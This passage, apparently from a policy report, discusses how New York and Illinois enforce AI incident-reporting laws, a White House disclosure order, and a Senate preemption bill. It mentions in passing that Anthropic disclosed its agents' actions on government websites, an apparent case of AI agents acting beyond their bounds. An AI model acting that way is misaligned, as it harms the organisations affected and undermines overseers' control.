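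Enforcement still depends more on public attention. In New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can go to court for the main penalties, and neither law gives victims a new right to sue. Both attorneys general are elected and have many other cases to choose from, so they have more reason to pursue a well-known failure than an obscure one. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits itself, but the offices that receive AI incident reports cannot similarly stop a developer because of an incident. Publicity also prompted federal action in October 2026. Kahn reports that after Anthropic disclosed its agents' actions on government websites, the White House ordered leading developers to disclose any similar incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. Kahn describes the order as the closest the administration had come to a mandate.

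The state laws may also need defending in Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. In return, the bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a model could do more to prevent harm than a confidential report to a state office. But a federal agency would have to decide when to block one, and if the bill removed the state deadlines and audits without replacing them, the agency might have to learn about many failures from the news.
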